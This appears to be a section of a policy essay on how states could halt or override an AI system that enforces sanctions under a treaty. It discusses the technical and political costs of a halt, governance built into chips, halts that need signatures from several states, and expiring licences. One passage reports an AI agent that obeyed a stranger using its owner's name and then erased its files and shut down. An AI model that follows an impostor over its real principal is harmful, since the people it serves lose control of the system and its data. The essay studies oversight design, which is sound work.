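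Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar problem with the rules built into their chips. Changing the rules would probably require the consent of several states, so a state that had secretly found a way around them could block a repair and be the only one free of the rules. They also consider giving each set of rules a limited lifetime. By extrapolation, a limited lifetime for an enforcer's mandate would change who gains from a deadlock. If the mandate never expires, a state that benefits from a fault can keep the faulty system running by blocking a repair, whereas a mandate that needs renewal lets a state that plans to cheat end a sound system by blocking the renewal.

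Rivals may still keep a joint arrangement going if they fear its collapse. In a simple model by Aarne and Petrie, two states each value winning a race to develop AI 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and whichever breaks the agreement first has a 75% chance of winning. Even a 10% chance that the race would end in catastrophe could then be enough to keep both in the agreement. But the model concerns abandoning the agreement altogether, and a state could undermine an enforcer case by case without fearing a general collapse. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that states able to make their own chips could leave gradually by producing chips without the controls.

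### Two costs that central banks never had to separate

When a minister directs a central bank, its staff can change the interest rate the same day. The technical side of an override costs almost nothing, so economists could treat *c* as a political cost. For an AI enforcer, it helps to write

c = h + m

where *h* is the technical cost of halting the system, in time, money and damage, and *m* is the political cost of authorising the halt. The formula is an illustration, but Perez similarly separates the technical means of stopping a system from the authority to use them.

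For today's systems, *h* can be low. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks the work of AI models across the company's research computers and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the control system fails. The 35 seconds exclude the time people take to decide, and a single company controls the whole system. An enforcer with copies in several countries could take longer to halt, and halting it would not lift sanctions that governments were already carrying out.

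In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released a new model to the public, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from that model and from a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both from everyone, and the public version did not return worldwide until 1 July. According to Perez, the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but disputed the evidence and the procedure. An AI enforcer that ran in a single country could face the same risk of one government's order cutting off users everywhere.

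Perez also examined about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI, using two language models from different laboratories to classify them. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept, nobody stopped the system, though sometimes a stop had been possible in principle. In cases such as fraud or biased risk scores, usually nobody had clear authority to act, while people usually lacked the technical means to stop vehicles, robots and autonomous agents. The percentages are rough because reported incidents are not a random sample, but they suggest that lack of authority and lack of technical means arise separately. Anyone trying to stop an autonomous system that imposed economic sanctions could face both.

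### The case for and against a nearly free halt

Drafters could keep the technical obstacles to an override (*h*) close to zero and rely on its political consequences (*m*) for all the deterrence. A technical obstacle hinders an honest correction as much as an override meant to favour a violator, whereas a treaty can reduce the political consequences when a panel certifies an error. Technical obstacles also affect states unequally, because the state with the best engineers will probably get around them first. With few obstacles, operators can halt the enforcer quickly, which matters if a fault does damage every hour. They can also practise halting it regularly and find out whether the procedure still works.

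But the threat of political punishment deters a state only if others are willing to carry it out. If halting takes seconds, a state under sanction could halt the enforcer first and argue about it afterwards, and other governments might prefer to let the matter drop. A technical obstacle works even if no one is willing to punish the state. An easy halt also attracts impostors. Perez describes an AI agent that obeyed a stranger because he used its owner's name as his display name. At his request, it erased its files, gave up its administrator rights and shut down.

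People may also fail to halt an enforcer even when halting it is easy. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button required no skill or permission, so *h* and *m* were both close to zero. A treaty would have to give particular people both the power and the duty to halt a faulty enforcer.

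A halt is less dangerous if it leaves existing sanctions in place, only stops the enforcer from imposing new ones, and expires after 14 days. A state already under sanction then gains nothing from it. A state that expects to gain 6 from a year of cheating, spread evenly, would gain at most about 0.23 from two weeks without enforcement, so a small political penalty would deter it. This calculation fails if two weeks is long enough to hide missiles or finish a weapon.

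Digital signatures could prevent a state from halting the enforcer without permission. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that chips could require signatures from a supermajority for changes to the whole system, and from a smaller majority for limited adjustments. If a halt worked the same way, *h* would be close to zero for states with enough signatures and very high for anyone else. But a government could still cut the power to a data centre on its territory. Copies in several countries would protect against that, although Perez warns that a stop in one place may leave a system running elsewhere.

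Expiring licences could halt every copy of the enforcer at once. Suppose five states each decide every day whether to sign a fresh licence, and the enforcer runs only while it has at least *n* signatures. It halts when 6 − *n* states refuse to sign. If *n* is 1, as in one arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, all five must refuse, so one state that benefits from a fault can keep the system running. If *n* is 5, any state can halt it, including a violator. Drafters could make a halt politically easier or harder by changing *n*, without making it any slower. With *n* at 3, the accused state and two allies could still halt the enforcer, so existing sanctions would have to stay in force while it was off.
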